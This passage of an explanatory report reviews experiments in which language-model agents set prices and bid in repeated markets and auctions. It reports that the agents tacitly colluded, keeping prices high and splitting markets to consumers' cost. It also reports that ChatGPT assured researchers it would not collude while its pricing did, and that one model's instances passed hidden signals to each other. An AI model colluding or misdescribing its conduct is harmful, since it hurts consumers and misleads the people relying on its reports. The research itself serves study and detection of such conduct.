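| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, earlier profit preferred | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 captured less of the monopoly profit than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but it still earned more than the competitive profit. Its results also varied a lot. If both firms had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have differed between firms, rounds or runs. The median profit was 29.19, an index of 0.60.

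In a test by Keystone, a consultancy, pairs of GPT-4o and o3-mini sellers instead experimented less over time and settled at the competitive price. Keystone points to its newer models and longer runs as differences from Fish and colleagues' experiment. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 is newer than both of Keystone's models. Longer runs might be, if agents eventually discover that undercutting is profitable. Keystone's test was small, so it shows that language-model sellers can compete but doesn't establish that they usually will.

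The sceptics' prediction has therefore not come true so far. In other work, Fish and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models tend to charge high prices, to varying degrees.

### Low bids in repeated auctions

Fish and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the auction from Banchio and Skrzypacz's study. Two bidders who valued the item equally bid against each other in a first-price auction for 300 rounds, and the competitive bid was the full value. In 12 of the 24 runs, the researchers used a prompt to remind the agent that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when it wins, and in the other 12 they reminded it that higher bids are more likely to win.

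Each bidder's average profit was 0.115 of the item's value with the reminder about lower payments and 0.006 with the reminder about winning. For an item worth 10, that is 1.15 and 0.06 per auction. Two bidders would each earn 1.15 if they always tied at 7.70. The most each could earn by colluding is 5, so the collusion index is about 0.23 for the first prompt and 0.01 for the second.

The GPT-4 agents bid less than their value even though they were told the lowest winning bid after each auction. The same information had made the Q-learning programs bid competitively. A Q-learning program uses it to correct its estimate for every possible bid, while a language model only receives it as part of its text input and may respond differently. An auctioneer therefore can't assume that a rule that makes one kind of bidder competitive will do the same for the other.

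### Dividing the market

Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two firms that could each make products A and B. The firms chose quantities instead of prices, and each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity of that product on sale. In the main version, one firm's cost per unit was 40 for A and 50 for B, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. Each agent had private notes and played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be.

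In equilibrium, each firm sells both products at about 63 and earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price of 70, it earns 1,800. A firm that went back into the other's market would gain 200 in the first round. But if the other firm then returned to competition for good, the firm that broke the arrangement would earn 356 less in every later round than if it had kept to it. The patience condition from the grim-trigger example gives a threshold of 0.36, so even fairly impatient firms could sustain the division.

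In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the two firms split the products completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what consumers would have been willing to pay and what they paid, was 73 percent of what it would have been under competition. Agents did not return to a market after leaving it, which Lin and colleagues interpret as an implicit understanding that the other firm would retaliate. The agents still divided the market when the costs differed by only 1.

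However, the prompt made this outcome easier to reach by telling agents that producing "a very low quantity - or even none" of a product might be justified, especially when its cost was high. Each firm could also tell from the cost difference which product to keep. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few restricted output in a way that hurt consumers. Dividing the market need not hurt consumers if each firm specialises in what it makes cheaply and produces plenty of it.

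### What the agents can see

Most of these agents could see exactly what their rivals had charged or bid. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested how much this matters. The products in their market are identical, so the cheaper seller gets every customer, and competition between two sellers should drive the price down almost to cost.

Standard learning programs mostly did so, although some needed millions of rounds. Bichler and colleagues tried 28 pairings of seven such programs, including programs paired with copies of themselves, and 25 of the pairings ended near the competitive price. They then compared two designs for language-model agents:

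- A raw-history agent reads the prices from past rounds, including its rival's, and names one price every round, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment.
- A summary agent reads a summary of its own results and doesn't see its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it gives a probability for each possible price, and a program draws the prices at random from these.

When two raw-history agents competed, consumers got 15 percent of the total gains from trade. When two summary agents competed, consumers got 95 percent.

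The two designs differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues started from a market like Fish and colleagues' and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Letting the agent give probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the average markup over the competitive price, and so did summarising the history. With all the changes together, prices rose only 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Shortening the raw history made no difference, so the form of the information mattered more than the amount.

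The agents' notes also changed. When agents saw raw histories and the rival's prices, at least 96 percent of their notes discussed the rival, for example by planning to avoid a price war or to set a high price for the rival to follow. When agents saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden, at most 6 percent did, and the agents wrote instead about which prices had earned money. This supports the objection that the high prices depend on seeing the rival's prices.

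Yet hiding prices from only one seller may not prevent collusion. In one run, a raw-history agent faced an agent that chose its probabilities every round from summaries and could not see its rival's price. The highest price allowed was 0.36, and competitive prices were at most about 0.13. The raw-history agent kept returning to high prices. The other agent kept making sales as it raised its own price, so it raised it further, usually staying below its rival. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, and the agent with less information earned 71 percent of the profit.

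When Bichler and colleagues let both of these agents see prices, the market price averaged 0.356, almost the maximum. Both results come from single runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance. They also show that the firm keeping the price high does not necessarily earn the most from it.

A raw-history agent can collude even with a very simple program. One program raised its price by a step whenever it made a sale and lowered it by a step whenever it didn't. From round 3, the agent matched its price exactly. The two then split the customers, so the program made a sale every time and kept raising its price. By round 21, both prices were at the maximum. But another program learned quickly from the agent's visible prices and stayed one or two steps below them. After about 200 rounds, the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Over 300 rounds, the program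 earned 71 percent of the profit.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and do not argue that the high prices are an equilibrium. An agent at the maximum price might gain by undercutting its rival once. Hiding prices is more practical in an auction, where the auctioneer can keep losing bids secret, than in an online shop, which has to show its prices to customers and therefore to rivals.

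### Do more competitors help?

Most of these experiments had only two firms. Tolety (2025), in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, varied the number of bidders in repeated Dutch auctions, where the price on offer changes until somebody accepts it. A platform posted payouts, and language-model bidders decided when to accept. Because the platform paid the bidders, they could collude by waiting for higher payouts.

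Tolety derives the level of patience at which bidders can sustain collusion. A simple example shows why it should depend on how many there are. Suppose n bidders all wait for a high payout that leaves a profit of S, and chance decides who gets it. Each earns S/n on average. A bidder that accepts slightly earlier gets almost all of S, but competition then leaves nobody a profit in later auctions. The patience condition becomes

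δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.50 for two bidders, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. In Tolety's simulations, payouts were above the competitive level with few bidders and fell back to it as the number of bidders grew. Some models accepted at an obvious common point, while others waited in line with the theoretical incentives. Tolety concludes that changing a market's structure can do more to prevent collusion than limiting the models' abilities.

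*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports less reassuring results from three experiments in which five GPT-4 firms chose how much to produce and invest. Prices stayed above the competitive level, mainly because the leading firms produced less, and every firm earned at least its competitive profit. The firms also chose the most profitable level of investment 99.8 percent of the time, so they were not simply bad at the task. These results don't show that the firms would have punished a rival for producing more.

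In single runs of Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market, three raw-history agents averaged a price of 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, and four such agents all charged the maximum of 0.36 from round 74 on. When raw-history agents shared a three-firm market with agents that chose probabilities from summaries, prices ended close to the competitive level. In these few runs, the agents' design seems to have mattered more than their number.

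Theory doesn't rule out tacit collusion among five firms any more than between two, since agents told to maximise long-run profit may be patient enough to sustain it in both cases. But with more firms, it is more likely that at least one will undercut the others. A purchaser choosing between two bidders and ten should therefore prefer ten, but shouldn't assume that ten similar agents will compete.

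When there are few firms, prices can also be high without collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) tested whether agents punished deviations and whether bids stayed high when the agents ignored future profits. In two networks with low demand, the tests found evidence of punishment, but bids also stayed high when the agents ignored future profits. In a network with medium demand and large cost differences, bids were high with no sign of punishment. The likely cause was market power, since some sellers can charge more when a network leaves customers with few alternatives.

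### How much depends on the wording?

In Fish and colleagues' auctions, changing one reminder in the prompt almost eliminated the bidders' profits, so a single figure for how often language models collude would mean little without the exact prompt. The sellers' prices depended less on the wording, and stayed above the competitive level even when the prompt included a reminder about undercutting.

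The effect of a change in wording can also be hard to predict. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, telling agents to prefer earlier profit left the average price almost unchanged, although in theory it should have lowered prices. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as under the original undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future, even to make it less important, may have led the model to reason about it more.

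A direct instruction had a much larger effect. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how. Pairs of agents with long-run goals then charged 29 percent less than the competitive price, so they also missed it, but in customers' favor. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that enforcers may be unable to check whether they have.

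Testing a model's prices is a more reliable check for collusion than asking the model about its intentions. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using it to help set prices would lead a seller to collude with other sellers. It said no, and added that coordinating prices with competitors is illegal in many places. A shopkeeper who trusted that answer could have given GPT-4 the profit prompt in good faith and ended up charging close to the monopoly price.

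## Whether agents built on the same model collude more

In most of the experiments described so far, every agent in a market ran on the same model, so researchers can't tell from the high prices whether sharing a model made any difference. To find out, they have to compare pairs of agents that share a model with pairs that don't.

There are two reasons to expect a shared model to help agents collude. In the market where the competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 5.50, sellers without messages can't agree on which price in between to aim for, but two agents with the same weights might both settle on 5. They might also predict each other well, since each would respond to a price cut roughly as the other would. Separate API calls wouldn't prevent either effect.

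*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theory of two sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model, which has some bias towards recommending high prices. If the model's outputs follow that bias only loosely, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome, but high prices can persist once the outputs follow it closely enough to pass a critical threshold. A firm that configures its model to give reproducible answers could therefore make collusion more likely without meaning to. Cao and Hu also let the bias change as the model is retrained, so their result isn't about fixed weights alone.

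### Focal points

A focal point is an option that stands out, so that people who can't communicate expect each other to choose it. Suppose two people each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100, so they match much more often than that. Two sellers could settle on a round price such as 5 in the same way.

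In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a color or a positive number. Some participants could give any valid answer, some had to match another participant, and some had to avoid matching. The models answered in separate calls with no shared context. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs that agreed.

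| Pair | Any answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |

Copies of one model matched most often, but they also did so when they had no reason to match. The instruction to match raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. The copies' advantage therefore seems to come more from similar habits than from special skill at predicting a copy, though copies also had less room to improve. When Ballestero and colleagues told models they were facing an identical copy, the models wrote about it in their reasoning, but their answers changed little on average.

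The last column also matters for collusion, because bidders who take turns winning have to act differently from each other in each auction. Copies of one model are bad at this unless their texts differentiate them, for example through different costs or a record of who won last.

Language models don't always find the same focal points as people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched each other at least as well as people did, but people who were trying to match clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. When the choice was between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, two people trying to match would agree about 87 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for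 two models. People mostly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate.

On other questions, people given five times of the week overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. People given four US states and Ontario favored Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. Many models given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning did not help, and sometimes ended in an elaborate argument for taking the first option.

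Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinated better than a mixture of families. But a preference that models seem to share because of their weights may depend on a shared prompt. For example, two agents that both choose the first option will match only if their options are listed in the same order.

Sharing a model may also help agents understand each other when some text passes between them. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) gave one instance of a model two words, told it which was the target, and had it describe both. A separate instance of the same model read the descriptions and had to pick the target. The instances succeeded on a word pair only if the second picked correctly with each word as the target, which would happen 25 percent of the time by chance. Five of seven models succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when they could write anything.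 Most did much worse when they had to avoid obvious signals, but one still succeeded on 92 percent of word pairs.

In a smaller test, instances from different model families succeeded 40 to 83 percent of the time. The comparison favors same-model pairs because Shirnin and Kudelya used only word pairs on which each model had already succeeded with a copy of itself. Both instances in the game also have the same goal and a text to work with, and rival bidders in a sealed auction have neither.

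### Four models in eleven markets

Lee tested whether a common model helps sellers both find a high price and keep it, using the four-seller market described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. All agents had the same instructions and saw the last 20 rounds. Each kept its own notes, and they could not communicate.

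Four markets used a single model, six had two firms on each of two models, and one used all four models. Lee ran each of these 11 compositions 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50 rounds. For each mixture, the third column of the table shows the average of its models' single-model results, which is what we would expect if mixing had no effect of its own.

| Market | Collusion index | Index expected without a mixing effect | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
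|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
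| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Four Claude agents captured 79 percent of the monopoly rent, the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition. Gemini agents captured 72 percent, DeepSeek agents 24 percent and GPT agents none. Sharing a model was therefore not enough for successful collusion, and the outcome depended heavily on which model the agents shared. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

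The opening prices are the best evidence for a common focal price. All 220 Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude agents at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. DeepSeek and GPT agents opened at widely varying prices, so identical weights don't always produce an identical first choice.

A focal price can also hurt the sellers. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, and each firm earned less than half what it would have earned by competing. On average, customers in the all-Gemini and all-GPT markets were also worse off than they would have been under a monopoly.

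Contrary to the hypothesis, Gemini and Claude together captured more of the rent than either did alone. Adding Gemini agents to a DeepSeek market also raised prices, while Claude and DeepSeek together did worse than expected. Lee attributes these results to when the agents stop adjusting their prices. Gemini agents start with the highest prices and stop lowering them at the highest level. After about 30 rounds, both Gemini and Claude agents rarely change their prices, so the market stays near the level it has reached. But in Lee's main test, none of the seven mixing effects is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the explanation rests on the overall pattern.

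The result most favorable to the hypothesis comes from the market with all four models, the only one without a same-model pair, where the index was 0.38 below the expected level. But this market also had only one Gemini agent to keep prices up and one GPT agent whose price kept moving, which could also explain the low index. Two GPT agents were enough to stop most markets from settling, even with Gemini or Claude as the other model. A better test would use four different models that each sustain high prices in a market of their own.

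### Who led and who profited

The model that kept prices high did not earn the most. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. That 6-cent gap gave the DeepSeek agents an index of 0.87 and the Gemini agents 0.59. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT agents. With all four models in one market, Claude agents earned slightly more than DeepSeek agents.

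Economists call this pattern price leadership. One firm keeps its price high, and its rivals charge slightly less and take some of its customers. The leader could end the arrangement by cutting its own price, but the leaders in these markets seldom did. After round 30, when a rival undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round 22 percent of the time, Claude agents 18 percent and DeepSeek agents 31 percent.

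Because there was so little punishment, these high prices fit the broad sense of collusion better than the narrow one. They also don't support the idea that same-model agents collude because each expects the other to retaliate. Models that reason more before choosing a price might notice that undercutting is profitable, or they might plan a proper punishment. We can't tell which from Lee's results, because they come from cheap models with minimal reasoning.

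### Unequal goals, data and algorithms

Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' patience as well as the model. Most of their agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights, in the market where two sellers have a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The instructions gave a patient agent a discount factor of 0.95 and a shortsighted agent a discount factor of 0. Each condition had 10 runs. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

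| Agents | Average price | Rise above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two shortsighted agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one shortsighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| One with 32 billion weights, one with 14 billion | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and fixed Q-learning program | 1.51* | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58* | 8% |
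| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51* | 3% |

(An asterisk marks conditions that never settled. For these, the table gives the lowest price in the last round, averaged over the runs, so typical prices were somewhat higher.)

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when agents differ, but their results on patience have a simpler possible explanation. Prices rose 10 percent with one patient and one shortsighted agent, about halfway between the 0 percent with two shortsighted agents and the 22 percent with two patient ones. Replacing a patient agent with a shortsighted one lowered prices, but the mismatch itself doesn't seem to have lowered them further.

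The result for unequal data has a clearer basis in theory. A firm has less to fear from undercutting if its rival may not notice. Let ρ be the probability that the rival detects a price cut, and let C, D and N be the profits from colluding, undercutting and competing, as before. Keppo and colleagues show that the patience condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the market with prices between 4 and 5.50, a firm earns 20.25 by colluding at 5.50, 22.50 by cutting its price to 4, and 18 by competing. The threshold for collusion is the lowest weight a firm can put on tomorrow's profit, relative to today's, and still keep to the high price. It is 0.50 if the rival notices every cut, 0.67 if it notices half of them, and 1 if it notices none. At a threshold of 1, no firm that prefers profit today to profit tomorrow would keep to the high price.

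In the experiment, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices could still see its own sales fall. This may be why prices dropped without becoming fully competitive. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent with less data held its price at 1.60, while the other tested lower prices and settled at 1.55.

Differences in model size hardly affected the final price, although the agents took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In a typical run, the larger model held a fairly steady price, the smaller one moved towards it, and the larger one then dropped slightly below. The larger model, as leader, therefore ended up with the lower price, unlike the Gemini agents in Lee's markets. Both models are small Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so this is a weak test of how models with little in common behave together.

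Keppo and colleagues trained two Q-learning programs against each other until their choices stopped changing, then put one of them in a market with a language-model agent. The language-model agents wrote about keeping prices stable to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning programs kept jumping between prices, and no pair settled within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues think the programs couldn't interpret the other agent's prices as an invitation to cooperate. Another possibility is that each program had fitted its strategy to its training partner. Even the program that kept learning had only 1,000 rounds to adapt, which is very few for Q-learning.

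### Correcting for the number of sellers

The price rises for three, four and five sellers are hard to compare with the others because Keppo and colleagues measured them all against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls when more sellers enter the market. Lee, who used the same demand formula and settings, gives 1.33 for four sellers, and the formula gives about 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

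| Sellers | Price | Competitive price for that number | Rise above it | Share of the gap to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

Adding sellers beyond three still made collusion harder, but the effect is weaker than it first appears. Four sellers charged about the same percentage above their competitive price as two did. With five sellers, even the lowest price averaged 15 percent above the competitive price. In the three-seller market, the sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00. Because that is a round number, they may have settled on it as a focal point without working out that it was the most profitable price.

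Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient agents charged 2.31, which is 57 percent above the competitive price. As before, unequal patience and unequal data lowered prices, to 2.00 (36 percent above the competitive price) and 2.09 (42 percent above) respectively. Both prices were still above the monopoly price of 1.92.

The two patient agents had set their prices so much too high that they lost many customers. If both firms charged the average price, the collusion index would be about 0.14 for the two patient agents and 0.96 for the pair with unequal patience. Giving the agents unequal patience helped customers a little, but at those average prices it would also have made the firms far more money.

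### What counts as a different agent

The two studies appear to disagree about whether variety protects customers, but they mean different things by it.

| What differs between the agents | Do they share weights? | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's model (Lee) | Not across models | No clear effect on average |
| Model size (Keppo and colleagues) | No | Almost none, but slower to settle |
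| Goal (Keppo and colleagues) | Yes | Price rise falls from 22 to 10 percent |
| Data (Keppo and colleagues) | Yes | Price rise falls from 22 to 7 percent |
| Algorithm (Keppo and colleagues) | No, one agent isn't a language model | Price rise falls to 2 or 8 percent |

In the experiments with two language-model agents, collusion fell most when the agents had identical weights but different goals or data. Using a different model with the same goal and data made much less difference. According to Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that pairs from different providers colluded about as much as same-model pairs. Requiring competing firms to buy from different AI companies might therefore achieve little if every firm told its agent to maximize long-run profit and could see the others' prices.

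Common weights could still encourage collusion. All four DeepSeek-R1 agents in a market, or all four Claude agents, might share a tendency that a different model would disrupt, and the result from Lee's market with four different models is consistent with that. Agrawal and colleagues tested groups of sellers on different models, but those sellers could message each other, so the results can't settle the question for isolated agents.

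### Separating weights from instructions

Lee's agents shared instructions even when they ran on different models, so the identical opening prices could come from the prompt as well as the weights. The prompt gave a unit cost of 1 and allowed prices from 0 to 5. Claude's opening price of 2.50 is the midpoint of that range, and Gemini's 3.00 is the midpoint between the cost and the maximum. If the agents chose their prices this way, raising the maximum to 9 should move Claude's opening price to 4.50 and Gemini's to 5.00. Two Gemini agents given different maximums would then open at different prices, despite having the same weights.

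To separate the two influences, an experimenter would need to vary both at once:

| | Same instructions | Differently written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Both could help the agents coordinate | Only common weights could help |
| Different models | Only common instructions could help | Neither could help |

The differently written instructions would have to give the same goal, costs and market data, because changing any of those could lower prices by itself. They could differ in wording, in the order of the facts and in any example numbers. Each firm would also need the same temperature and the same kind of notes.

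The experimenter would then run three markets, one with only Gemini agents, for example, one with only Claude agents, and one with both. Comparing the mixed market with the average of the two single-model markets keeps one model's high prices from being mistaken for an effect of sharing a model. Lee has already made this comparison with common instructions, and the mixed market's index was 0.16 higher. The comparison still has to be made with differently written instructions. If common weights help agents collude by themselves, the single-model markets should then have the higher index. If common instructions account for most of the collusion, the index should fall in all three markets.

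This would still not show whether agents with the same weights are better at finding a price or at predicting each other's responses. To separate the two, the experimenter could save a market in which prices are already high and continue it several times, sometimes with the original agents and sometimes with a different model running one firm. The new model would get the same instructions, history and notes. Since the agents would already have found the price, a common focal point could no longer explain a difference between the continuations. The experimenter could also force one firm to cut its price, to see whether same-model agents punish undercutting more than mixed pairs do or return to the high price sooner.

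The experiment would mainly measure prices and profits, because residual correlation (how much bids move together beyond the effect of public information) can be high without collusion. It would also need many pairs of models. Twenty runs of Gemini with Claude give a reasonable estimate for that pair, but even a thousand would reveal little about any other.

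## Correlated bids without any agreement

A seller can lose money just because two bidders' bids rise and fall together, even if the bidders don't communicate, punish each other or bid less on average. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in a first-price auction and look for signs of it in language-model agents.

The seller receives only the highest bid, so it benefits whenever either bidder bids high. If both bid high in the same auctions, the second high bid earns the seller nothing extra, and in the remaining auctions both bids are low.

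### Two bids that always match

Xu and colleagues split each bid into two parts:

bid = part explained by public information + unexplained part

The explained part of a bid covers the bidder's usual level and its response to facts that an outside analyst can see, such as order size. Two competitors would both bid more for a larger order, so their bids would be correlated even if the bidders had no connection to each other. The residual correlation is the correlation between the unexplained parts of their bids.

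Suppose the public information is the same in every auction, and each of two bidders is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the chance that both are below some amount x is x × x = x². The highest bid therefore has a probability density of 2x, and its expected value is

∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3

If the two bids always match, the highest bid is the common bid, which averages 1/2. The seller loses a quarter of its revenue, even though each bidder bids each amount as often as before.

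| How the bids are related | B's bid when A bids 0.8 | Expected highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Anything from 0 to 1 | 2/3 |
| Always match | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| Always add up to 1 | 0.2 | 3/4 |

Taking turns to bid high would help the seller, as the last row shows. A cartel that rotates its winners makes money because the winner can bid low along with the other members, but this changes the bidders' individual bids.

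### Why one bidder's history isn't enough

Suppose an analyst has A's complete bidding history but not B's. In 1,000 auctions, about 100 of A's bids will be between 0.8 and 0.9, whether or not B's bids match them. A test that uses only A's history will therefore flag A as often as an independent bidder. If the test wrongly flags 5 percent of independent bidders, it also flags 5 percent of matching ones, and a longer history of A's bids doesn't help tell the two apart.

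With both histories, the analyst can plot A's bids against B's. The points fill a square if the bids are independent and lie on its diagonal if they match. Xu and colleagues simulated eight bidders, two of whom had perfectly matched residuals. After 20,000 rounds, a set of single-bidder tests detected the match 2 percent of the time, and a pairwise test detected it every time. Weaker correlations take more rounds to detect. In this market, a pairwise test has about an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22 in 200 rounds, or 0.022 in 20,000.

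Economists already compare bidders with one another to look for cartels. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) presents a test for bid rigging in procurement auctions and applies it to construction firms in the US Midwest.

The argument against single-bidder tests holds only if the common influence on the bids is new in every round. If the influence carries over from one round to the next, each bidder's own bids become correlated over time, and a single-bidder test can detect that correlation.

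A test of one bidder's price levels can't detect this conduct. Xu and colleagues conclude the same about price-level tests in general, but the winning bids do change, averaging 1/2 in the example instead of 2/3. A seller that knows what independent bidders would have paid can detect the loss, and with both bidders' histories it can estimate that figure by shuffling each bidder's residuals between rounds.

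Another single-bidder audit, proposed by Jason Hartline and colleagues, checks whether a bidder could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its bids with others. Xu and colleagues find that this doesn't separate the two cases either. Random variation in its bids costs a bidder money, but it costs less when the rival's bids vary with them. In one of their simulations, with items worth up to 1, a bidder could have gained 0.0193 per auction by changing its bids when the residuals were independent, but only 0.0047 when they were almost perfectly correlated. An audit lenient enough to pass the independent bidders would therefore also pass the correlated ones.

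### Who gains what the seller loses

If A and B are the only bidders and both value the item at 1, one of them always wins, so any revenue the seller loses becomes their profit. Their joint profit rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when their bids match.

A third bidder can take the gain instead. If C always bids 0.9, A or B outbids it in 19 percent of auctions when their bids are independent, but only 10 percent when they match. Matching lowers A and B's joint profit from 0.0093 to 0.0050 per auction and the seller's revenue from 0.9097 to 0.9050. C benefits because it wins more often at the same price.

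Xu and colleagues simulated groups of two to five correlated bidders with up to six outsiders. The correlated bidders gained in every simulation where all bids, including the outsiders', had an unexplained part. In one case with two correlated bidders and two outsiders, the correlated pair's joint profit rose by 0.0055 and the seller's revenue fell by 0.0034, even though the pair won slightly less often.

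Each bidder could still do better by changing its strategy. For example, if a common influence raises both bids by 0.10, a bidder who knows this should raise its own by only 0.05. If both keep adjusting like this, the influence disappears from their bids and the auction becomes competitive. Unlike tacit collusion between patient rivals, this pattern lasts only while neither bidder looks for a better response.

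### Twenty models bidding on the same orders

Two agents on the same model could have correlated residuals without any agreement, because they process the same public information with the same weights. If the model overreacts to an unusual combination of facts, both agents will bid too much whenever that combination occurs.

Xu and colleagues tested 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three different prompts, which made 60 agents, and had every agent bid on the same artificial orders for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. The market experiments with mixed models did not include agents that shared a model but had different prompts.

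Each order had six features, including its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. The simplest analysis removed the linear effects of two features from the bids, and a stricter one removed those of all six. The strictest also allowed for nonlinear effects and combinations of features. It predicted each bid with a formula fitted to other rounds, so the formula could not adapt to chance patterns in the bids it was predicting.

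At temperature 0.3, the residual correlation for same-model pairs was 0.110 in the simplest analysis, 0.059 in the stricter one and 0.053 in the strictest. For pairs on different models, it fell from 0.023 to 0.0001. The table gives results from the strictest analysis at every temperature.

| Temperature | Same-model pairs (95% interval) | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 (−0.025 to 0.154) | 0.006 |
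| 0.3 | 0.053 (0.030 to 0.078) | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 (−0.025 to 0.031) | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 (−0.032 to 0.014) | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 (−0.024 to 0.015) | −0.001 |

The result at temperature 0.3 supports the idea that common weights can make bids move together even when the prompts differ. This doesn't hold for every model, since the averages for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to 0.17. At temperature 1.0, the default for many hosted models, there was no sign of an effect. A higher temperature adds independent variation to each agent's bids, which weakens the correlation between them. The decline with temperature was statistically significant, although only the interval at 0.3 excludes zero.

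A correlation of 0.053 is very small. Suppose two bidders have the same explained bid, and the unexplained parts of their bids follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cents. Compared with independent bids, perfect correlation would lower the expected highest bid by 5.6 cents, while a correlation of 0.053 would lower it by 0.15 cents. A seller watching a single pair would need about 1,400 rounds for an even chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero.

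Xu and colleagues don't report how much the agents' correlation would have cost a seller, because the estimate changed about tenfold depending on the analysis. They also excluded models that bid nearly the same amount every time, since correlation can't be measured without variation, although the bids of two such agents might match most closely of all. They tested mostly small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

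An even more flexible analysis might have removed more of the correlation. In *Beyond Independent Values* (2026), a study of advertising auctions, the simulated bids of two brands had a correlation of 0.66 after allowing for differences between search queries. Also allowing for the level of demand reduced it to 0.16, and holding both the query and the random demand shock fixed left no measurable correlation. The brands' bids moved together because demand for both rose and fell at the same time.

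### Correlated forecasts

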